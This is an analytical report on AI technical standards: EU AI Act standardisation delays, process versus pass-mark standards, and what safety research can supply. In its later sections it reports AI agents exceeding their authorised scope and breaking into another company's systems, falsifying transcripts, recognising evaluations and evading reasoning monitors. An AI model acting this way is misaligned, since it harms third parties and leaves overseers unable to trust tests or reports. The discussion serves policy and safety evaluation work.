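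The Code also carries less legal weight than a cited standard. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even if a signatory shows that it has done what the Code describes, the AI Office can still ask whether that was enough, without first having to overcome a presumption.

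There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a harmonised standard has to pass through recognised standards bodies, national votes and a formal citation, and the Code did not. But it is odd that a company that sets its own threshold under prEN 18228 may one day get a presumption of conformity, when a company that follows the Code's fairly precise rules on who monitors whom gets none.

### The case for process standards and the case against

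| Document | Status | Main demand | What the organisation decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework | Voluntary; under revision | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | Its risk tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; auditors can certify | Run a management system for AI | Its risk criteria and choice of controls |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Apply general risk management to AI | Its risk criteria and how far to follow the advice |
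| EN 18286 | European standard, 2026 | Run a quality system aimed at complying with the AI Act | Its quality objectives and route to compliance |
| prEN 18228 | European draft, 2026 | Set criteria, reduce risks and evaluate the remainder | The acceptable level of risk |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary; endorsed by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks; assign responsibility | Its risk tiers and what resources are appropriate |

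The main argument for writing standards this way is that they have to fit very different systems. NIST designed its framework to apply in any sector, to any use and to organisations of any size, and no single error rate would suit all of them. Many false alarms are acceptable in a tool that selects mammograms for a second look, because a radiologist will check them and a missed cancer may be fatal. The same rate would be intolerable in a system that accuses people of fraud. NIST also points out that AI systems often perform tasks differently from people, so human performance is not a ready-made baseline.

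Process standards also go out of date slowly. A pass mark for chatbots written in early 2023 would test for abilities and failures that have since changed greatly, whereas a requirement to test against the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. Such documents can still date for reasons unrelated to progress in AI. In 2025, for example, the White House ordered changes to the political vocabulary of the NIST framework.

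A process can catch real failures too. Under prEN 18228, the Dutch tax authority would have had to treat discrimination as a possible harm of its risk model, estimate its likelihood and record how the authority responded. It would have been hard to do that honestly and keep nationality as a risk factor. Writing a criterion down before testing also makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards, because an inspector can compare the result with the criterion and ask the company to explain any change to the criterion.

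One objection to letting providers set their own limits is that an inspector has no agreed figure to compare those limits with. The inspector can ask for the reasons behind a generous limit, but if the provider has documented it and stayed within it, the paperwork is in order. The provider also has a financial interest in how generous the limit is, because a stricter one may mean months of extra work or no product, while most of the harm from a looser one falls on other people. Even a sincere company would be setting the limit for people who had no say in it. Whether companies follow a process without changing what they do is a separate question, which depends on evidence about certification.

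Experience with medical devices suggests that a general process standard can work, but not on its own. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The European draft prEN 18228 borrows from it and takes the same approach. But manufacturers of medical equipment do not have to set every limit themselves. IEC 60601-1, the basic safety standard for electrical medical equipment, caps the current that may leak into a patient. For parts designed for direct contact with the heart, the limit in normal use is 10 microamperes, which any competent laboratory can measure. Providers of AI hiring tools and chatbots have few comparable limits to follow.

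## Why are the standards late and few?

AI providers have few limits to follow, partly because most of the planned standards do not exist yet. More than three years after the European Commission requested harmonised standards on ten subjects, providers could rely on only one, which concerns quality management and has little bearing on how well an AI system must perform.

### The European timetable

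The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. On 22 May 2023 the Commission formally asked them for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. Legislators were still negotiating the law then, and the final text did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until 12 July 2024. JTC 21 then had about nine months to align its drafts with that text.

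In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the EU's Ombudsman that they had found problems with the level of detail of the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. These were basic faults, and the committee missed its deadline two months later. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August. The committee missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026.

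Legislators then postponed the rules themselves. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and public benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities to enforce the Act.

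Sources differ on when this happened. European Parliament Research dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal shows that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original requirements would have applied.

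The postponement will have effects after 2027, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

The first harmonised standard arrived that autumn. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality management standard in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows EN 18286 has a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for accuracy, data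 quality or human oversight, because the standards for those were still unfinished. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and referred companies to the Code of Practice instead.

### Deadlines and the speed of AI

Much of the delay comes from a timetable that was never realistic. A commonly cited average for a European standard is six years. The Commission's original request allowed 23 months, so the committee, JTC 21, would have had to work about three times as fast as usual. EN 18286 took just under 41 months from request to citation, which made it a year and a half late but still much quicker than average. Counted from the creation of JTC 21, it took five years and four months, which is closer to the average.

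An average European standard takes six years, which is a very long time in AI. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a committee had chosen Tier 4 in July 2025 as its measure of advanced mathematical ability, the test would have stopped distinguishing between the best models long before the standard came out.

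Benchmarks can become obsolete as models improve. This is a serious problem for any standard that relies on a particular benchmark, but it does not explain much of the delay in European standards. Those standards cover high-risk uses, and a limit on how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may reject does not become obsolete when models get better at mathematics. Requirements for keeping logs or documenting data also change slowly. Just Security rejects the idea that the law is behind simply because technology moves too fast. Its example is the American hiring guidelines, which agencies, Congress and the courts had decades to update.

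The law also kept changing while JTC 21 worked on the standards. The committee began from a proposal, received a request based on an unfinished text, had to adapt to the final Act, received a revised request and then saw legislators amend the Act. Keeping up with these changes must have taken some of its experts' time, although no published figure shows how much.

### Engineers, lawyers and the word "risk"

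Just Security argues that standards are late and few because safety engineers and lawyers use different concepts, and rules tend to adopt one profession's view and neglect the other's. One of its examples is the 2023 American executive order on AI, which a later administration revoked. The order's most detailed provisions covered tests for dangerous capabilities, an engineering idea. They did not specify what a lawyer would want to know first, which is how a test result should affect a company's liability if its system later caused harm.

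Some direct evidence of this problem comes from Europe. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk. The committee therefore had to write a new standard.

However, that standard was the first to be ready, so a conflict between concepts does not necessarily delay a committee more than its other difficulties do. The Commission has also tried to reduce misunderstandings by having officials explain the law to the technical experts. Seven officials are registered as observers of JTC 21, without a vote, and five of them come from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. Just Security's examples come from the texts of laws and orders. Evidence that misunderstandings between professions delayed the standards would have to come from the committee's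 discussions, and its minutes are not public.

### Money and experts

Just Security also describes standards bodies as often underfunded for their work. This is plausible, but the available figures are only for what the EU pays to help groups outside industry take part. The Commission's average annual grants are €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The total is about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover their work on standards for every kind of product.

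These organisations have to choose where to send people. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. The Commission's evaluation of the whole system found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among their main difficulties. A large company can more easily pay an employee to attend meetings for several years. Delay, whatever its cause, therefore makes it harder for poorer participants to stay involved.

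More money would help with this, but it would not quickly produce people who understand both machine learning and European product law. Organisations with small budgets can still have influence. Small Business Standards, for example, chairs the working group responsible for some of the most important standards, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

### Who sits on the committee

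It matters who takes part because, as Just Security argues, industry members of working groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose.

But companies also lose when a standard is late or vague. Without a cited standard, they have no presumption of conformity, and a court may later reject the method they devised themselves. The legislators who postponed the high-risk rules accepted that missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies would benefit most from a standard that arrives on time, gives legal protection and demands little. This interest could explain why drafts contain few numerical limits. It explains the missed deadlines less well, unless some companies foresaw that delay would lead to a postponement, and there is no public evidence that they acted on this.

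Outsiders cannot easily check how strong industry's position is. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large technology companies dominated the standards work. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

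The answer does not settle the matter. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness ran the questionnaire, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with industry clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. A majority of experts would also be a poor measure of influence, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes and some participants can devote far more time to drafting than others. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, whose partner or liaison status in JTC 21 allows them to comment on drafts.

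The committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings, unless the information is in the official minutes or the person consents. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for minutes of the working group on risk and quality management, officials replied that they did not receive them directly. Yet five officials in the responsible unit can log in to the committee's folders.

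### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. She therefore questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how.

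In its reply in February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely and check the results. But it argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's ruling on public access to standards did not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that publishing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission also rejected the complainant's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would prevent any company that provides AI systems from sending an expert.

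The objection to the conflict-of-interest rule is convincing, because a committee without anyone who builds AI systems would probably write poor standards for them. It is a much weaker reason for secrecy, since a company's engineer could take part and still disclose who pays their salary. The argument about legal effect also has a practical weakness, because by the time a standard is cited, the committee has made its choices and the public can no longer influence them. Each draft goes to public consultation, but commenters do not learn who proposed a clause or what alternatives the committee rejected. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might require access to such documents.

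Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office publicised this request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, and the Commission maintains that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for their own internal rules.

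### Who may decide what is acceptable

Better funding and open minutes would not remove another difficulty that Anjinho raised in her opening letter. Because the standards must protect fundamental rights, she wrote, CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The committee's experts are unelected, and their technical training does not qualify them to make such choices for everyone else. They also work by consensus, which is hard to reach when the disagreement is about values.

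The institutions with more authority have also avoided the choice. Legislators required "appropriate" accuracy. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It also believes the standards bodies should decide the technical content of standards, provided they follow the correct procedure and reflect the law. JTC 21's draft on risk management in turn leaves the choice to the provider.

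The Commission may send the question back to the committee. Its officials assess standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. A draft that lets each provider set its own limit seems unlikely to meet the first criterion. If the Commission applies the checklist strictly, the committee will have to return to the argument it avoided, which will delay the standard further.

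The Commission seems willing to be flexible. The checklist also asks for requirements on products rather than on a company's competence or resources, but the Commission cited EN 18286, which is entirely about how a company organises itself. It presumably did so because the Act itself requires a quality management system. There is no similar excuse for leaving a limit out of a standard on accuracy. In some areas the committee also lacks a reliable way to measure the property it would be limiting, and solving that takes research rather than negotiation.

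Of the proposed explanations, the reluctance to make value judgments best accounts for what the finished standards leave out. It explains the missed deadlines less well, because a committee can save time by leaving a hard question to someone else. EN 18286, for example, lets providers choose their own quality objectives, and it was the first standard to be ready.

### The United States and Canada

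The United States has no equivalent deadline because Congress has not passed a general AI law that relies on technical standards. A 1995 statute also requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical instead of writing their own, so NIST supports standards development without controlling it. In a pilot project that began in 2025, NIST staff write preliminary texts called "zero drafts" and give them to a private standards body to develop. The aim is to save time at the start, since the committee does not have to write a first draft from scratch.

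NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department reorganised and renamed it in June 2025. The centre tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Private industry is supposed to lead the writing of those standards. Neither the centre nor the rest of NIST can require a company to meet a particular error rate.

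The United States also has hardly any pass marks for AI, even though it had no rushed request and no need to satisfy the Commission's checklist. European procedure can explain why particular documents missed their deadlines, but it cannot be the main reason that pass marks are so rare. American companies do, however, have less need for a standard, because no law offers them a presumption of conformity for following one.

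Canada's failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have given the work to a government department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. A ministry answers to voters, at least indirectly, so this would have dealt with one objection to leaving value judgments to private committees. Critics objected that the rules were still unwritten, and in late 2023 the government responded by proposing a list of seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in employment and health care. The list clarified which systems the law would cover, but not how well they would have to perform.

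The immediate cause of the bill's failure was the prime minister's decision to end the parliamentary session in January 2025, which killed every government bill that had not passed. Just Security's explanation, that the bill failed because it lacked content, is probably too simple. Criticism of that lack had helped to keep C-27 in committee until then, but a government with more time might have amended the bill and carried on. In Europe, legislators passed the general law first and later had to postpone it because the detail was missing.

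## What can technical safety research give a standard?

Suppose a standards committee proposed a pass mark for AI agents, under which an agent may exceed the scope its user authorised in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. To make the clause enforceable, the committee would need five things from researchers:

- a definition of the property, so that everyone agrees on what exceeding the scope means
- a measure of it with a known error rate
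- a link between the threshold and the harm that failures cause
- safeguards with a known effect, for developers whose agents fail
- a test that other laboratories can repeat

Researchers already study this kind of failure. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent.

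### Defining and measuring a failure

The definition is fairly clear in OpenAI's evaluation, because the testers know which target they authorised. It would be less clear in an office, where an agent arranging a meeting might look at a colleague's calendar or cancel one of the colleague's appointments. A committee would have to decide where the agent's authority ends. Definitions are weakest for harms to people's rights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), notes that discrimination is difficult to capture in clear estimates, even qualitative ones.

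Someone then has to read the record of each task and decide whether the agent failed. Developers often give this job to another AI model, known as a judge. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures, an agent that fails once in 8,000 tasks will appear to fail once in 10,000. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable task in 1,000, an agent that never fails will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tasks.

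Researchers can estimate a judge's error rates by having people mark a sample of the same records, but they do not always do so. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) includes an imaginary submission to show a major machine-learning conference what good documentation looks like, and even that submission lists the judge's error rate as "not estimated".

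Other errors come from how tests are set up. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's wording can shift results considerably, and that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will. Tests can therefore show a large difference, such as that between 48 per cent and zero, but can rarely support a limit of one in 10,000.

### Connecting a threshold to harm

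The limit of one in 10,000 is still arbitrary. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of limits that regulators base on harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

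An agent that deletes the wrong draft and one that breaks into another company's servers have both exceeded their scope, so a single limit on how often agents may do so would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. The right limit also depends on the number of uses, because a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day if people gave an agent ten million tasks a day.

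Developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who would want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

Another common method is to compare a new model with an older one. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. Such comparisons are useful to customers, but they work poorly as a limit on risk because the baseline changes with each release. A rule that allowed each model to be 10 per cent riskier than the last would allow risk to more than double in eight releases.

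Researchers have begun to assess cyberattacks in a way that is closer to the aviation approach. They choose a typical attack, such as ransomware against a small firm, and divide it into steps. They estimate how often attackers succeed at each step without AI, use benchmark scores to estimate how much a model would help, and combine the results. If an attack has three steps and criminals succeed at each 20 per cent of the time, the whole attack works 0.8 per cent of the time. If AI raises the success rate at each step to 40 per cent, the attack works 6.4 per cent of the time, or eight times as often.

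A 2025 project applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. But the estimates rest partly on expert judgement, and for a risk such as losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant history to check them against. Of the five things a committee needs, research is furthest from supplying a threshold tied to harm.

### How many trials a threshold requires

A committee that kept the limit of one in 10,000 could at least calculate how much testing it requires. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks should have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives:

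n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. When p is one in 10,000, the agent has to complete 29,956 tasks without a failure, and the approximation gives 30,000. A clean record over 100 tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The imaginary submission by Vishwarupe and colleagues uses 2,400 prompts, which could at best establish a rate below one in 800.

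Agents that meet the standard can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. The committee could permit one failure and lengthen the test to about 47,400 tasks, which would raise that chance to 32 per cent. Longer tests cost more, especially if people have to check the results. At ten minutes per task, checking 30,000 tasks takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

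The tasks must also be independent. A laboratory might reach 30,000 tasks by running each of 300 scenarios 100 times. If an agent nearly always behaves the same way in the same scenario, this test provides little more information than 300 independent tasks, which would support a limit of about 1 per cent.

For the aviation limit, the same rule would require three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years of non-stop flight by a single aircraft. Safety engineers avoid the need for such long tests by breaking the problem into smaller ones. In the nuclear industry, they trace an accident back to the faults that could cause it, trace each fault forward to its possible outcomes, and combine the probabilities. This works because they know how a reactor's parts interact and how often many of them fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the parts of a large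 neural network.

### Why a pass may not carry over to real use

The calculation is also valid only if the test tasks resemble the agent's actual work. Suppose an agent never fails on 99 per cent of real tasks, but fails once in 50 on the remaining 1 per cent, which are in a language the testers did not include. Its overall failure rate is one in 5,000, double the limit, and no number of test tasks in the other languages would reveal this. Ziosi and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were less safe in languages with little training data.

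Some harms develop across many interactions rather than within a single task. Ziosi and colleagues cite the suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. A test that scores one exchange at a time could miss this pattern.

Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that quotes the card, reports that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although this does not establish that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it.

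More trials will not solve this. If an agent recognises half of 30,000 test tasks as tests, and may behave differently when it does, only the other 15,000 tell us about ordinary use. Those would support a limit of one in 5,000, but only if the testers could tell which tasks the agent had recognised. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about grading, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

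OpenAI acknowledges these limits in a change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI also forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment with its staff's traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Realistic tasks are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but a company's internal traffic may be quite unlike a hospital's or a bank's.

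### Safeguards of known effect

Suppose an agent exceeds its scope once in 1,000 tasks, and the developer adds a monitor that stops nine out of ten attempts to exceed its scope. Harmful failures fall to one in 10,000 tasks. If the monitor actually stops only eight out of ten, the rate is one in 5,000 and the product should fail. The developer therefore has to know the monitor's catch rate quite precisely, including when someone is trying to defeat it.

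According to Ziosi and colleagues, evidence for the effectiveness of frontier AI safeguards is severely limited, because many of the safeguards are new and some have no sustained record in real use. Techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model suppress it in most situations, but determined users can often bring it back. In a public competition in 2025, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

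Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one of the more promising safeguards. OpenAI said that if its current monitoring system had been running during the Hugging Face incident, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a judgement made in hindsight about one incident, so it doesn't show how often the system would catch others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed. It could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

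Monitors may also become less effective as models change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the ability to read a model's reasoning might be fragile. By December 2026, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, still described the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". A catch rate measured on one model may be wrong for its successor, so a standard would have to require new measurements with each release.

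### Letting other laboratories repeat the test

An inspector who doubts a developer's result must be able to rerun the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that rerunning is hardest for the most consequential claims. They distinguish five types of safety claim and describe what is usually missing from each.

| Type of claim | Example | What is usually missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, instructions for raters and reasons for the threshold |
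| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | The model that scored answers during training, and the test software |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons above a threshold | The test protocol and the reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its rules | The list of attempts and the scoring rules |
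| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A precise method and independent access |

Some of this secrecy is justified, since a published set of prompts about biological weapons could help someone build one. The proposal therefore has three tiers. Authors would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that were dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel instead. If that were impossible too, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

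Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards. For example, the 48 per cent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was measured without the model's production safeguards, so it is not the failure rate of the product.

The proposal's main weakness is its limited reach. A conference can set conditions only for the papers it publishes, and companies publish their system cards themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. They do for many research papers, but OpenAI could release GPT-6.2 Astra without it. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers a year. However, a standards body or regulator could apply the three tiers more widely, and the tiers don't require a scientific breakthrough. Repeatability is probably the first need developers could meet, but it would not make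 a poor test valid. If a model recognises that it is being tested, ten laboratories could repeat the test and all get the same misleading answer.

### Is interpretability ready?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. In principle it could help with several of these problems. A monitor that reads internal activity would not depend on what the model writes. Researchers could also look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the studies that influenced him.

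Some of these tools are already in use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has a practical reason to improve them, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

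The tools are also changing quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It averages over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It largely discards the noisy groups of positions and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They released the code so others can test it, but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. A standard that named the original J-lens would have been out of date within months. A safer standard would specify how accurate a monitor must be and leave the choice of tool open.

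Interpretability is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that it can show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". A standard could therefore require a developer to stop and investigate when a monitor finds signs of deception, but it could not yet treat the absence of such signs as proof that a model is safe.

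The Hugging Face investigation shows how far interpretability tools are from routine use. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for terms related to interpretability and found none. METR could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. A process standard could address that obstacle now by requiring developers to preserve a model after a serious incident.

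### Do researchers work on what standards need?

Lawmakers have often assumed that the methods needed to carry out their rules exist. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policies in the European Union, the United States and China with the techniques available at the time. The EU's AI Act required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but for many risks no evaluation existed. Europe and the United States both wanted developers to report very large training runs, although nobody could verify whether such a run was taking place. Chinese rules called for the protection of personal information, but no method could reliably stop a language model from revealing some of it under attack.

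Developers have many more evaluations now, but the survey by Ziosi and colleagues still finds a significant shortage of good, widely adopted ones. It lists 39 open problems across five stages of risk management. In planning, for instance, a developer has to decide where its responsibility ends when other companies build its model into their products. In identifying risks, it has to imagine unprecedented events, because incident databases favour whatever attracted public attention. In risk analysis, it has to turn test scores into estimates of real harm. Risk evaluation requires it to weigh together risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, and mitigation requires safeguards that last.

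The survey attributes only about a fifth of these problems to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Roughly a third arise because organisations do not apply good practice properly, and almost half because frontier AI fits badly with established risk management. The scientific problems are concentrated in analysis, where researchers measure things, and there are none in planning or evaluation, where someone sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. The survey's classification is a matter of judgement, but it suggests that more research would help a committee much more with writing a test method than with choosing a pass mark.

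It is harder to tell whether researchers choose the problems that a committee would want solved. Nobody seems to have counted across the field, so the best evidence is what leading teams say about their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems that it considers critical to making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on practical tasks. Anthropic's team made a similar change and wants most of its work to affect safety within 18 months.

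Both changes bring research closer to practical use, but a company and a standards committee need different things from it. If a new monitor catches more misbehaviour than the old one, Anthropic can benefit immediately, even if nobody knows exactly how much it misses. A committee would need someone to measure the miss rate on several companies' models, publish the method and repeat the work when the models change. This work is slow, and a research team that expects to replace its tool within months has little reason to do it.

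## What do AI companies write for themselves where no standard exists?

Companies release products without waiting for standards committees or researchers to finish. If a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and no standard defines it, the provider has to write its own definition. According to Just Security, this document then becomes the working meaning of the law. For example, if a government agency uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, the agency or its vendor will record how the system performs and why they consider that good enough. If the system later flags innocent people, courts and regulators will turn to that record because they have little else to judge the system by. Employers with AI hiring tools are in a similar position, and their internal files are coming to define in practice what Title VII requires.

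This is largely a prediction, since Just Security cites no judgment in which a court adopted a provider's definition. The Dutch benefits case also suggests a limit, because the data protection authority needed no technical standard to rule that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful. A provider's definition probably matters most when legality is a matter of degree, such as how many errors are too many, and least when the law forbids something outright. When the definition does count, people subject to the system's decisions cannot know that the company wrote the standard used in their case.

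Most of these files stay inside the company. Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which cover what the company does about catastrophic risks, and behaviour specifications, which cover how a model should act.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since published their own. A typical framework names a risk area, sets a capability threshold, describes how the company tests for it, lists safeguards and states who decides what happens next.

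Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. Two of its four risk areas concern chemical and biological weapons, a third concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. The fear is that this automation would speed up AI progress so much that the other dangers would arrive before anyone was ready for them.

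Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic defines doubling as achieving in one year what would take two years at the baseline pace. In its example, a baseline year triples both the computing power used and the efficiency of the algorithms, for a ninefold gain. A doubled pace would therefore give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year, rather than 18-fold.

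No single benchmark measures this. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. It then has to judge how much of any difference is due to AI rather than to extra staff or computing power.

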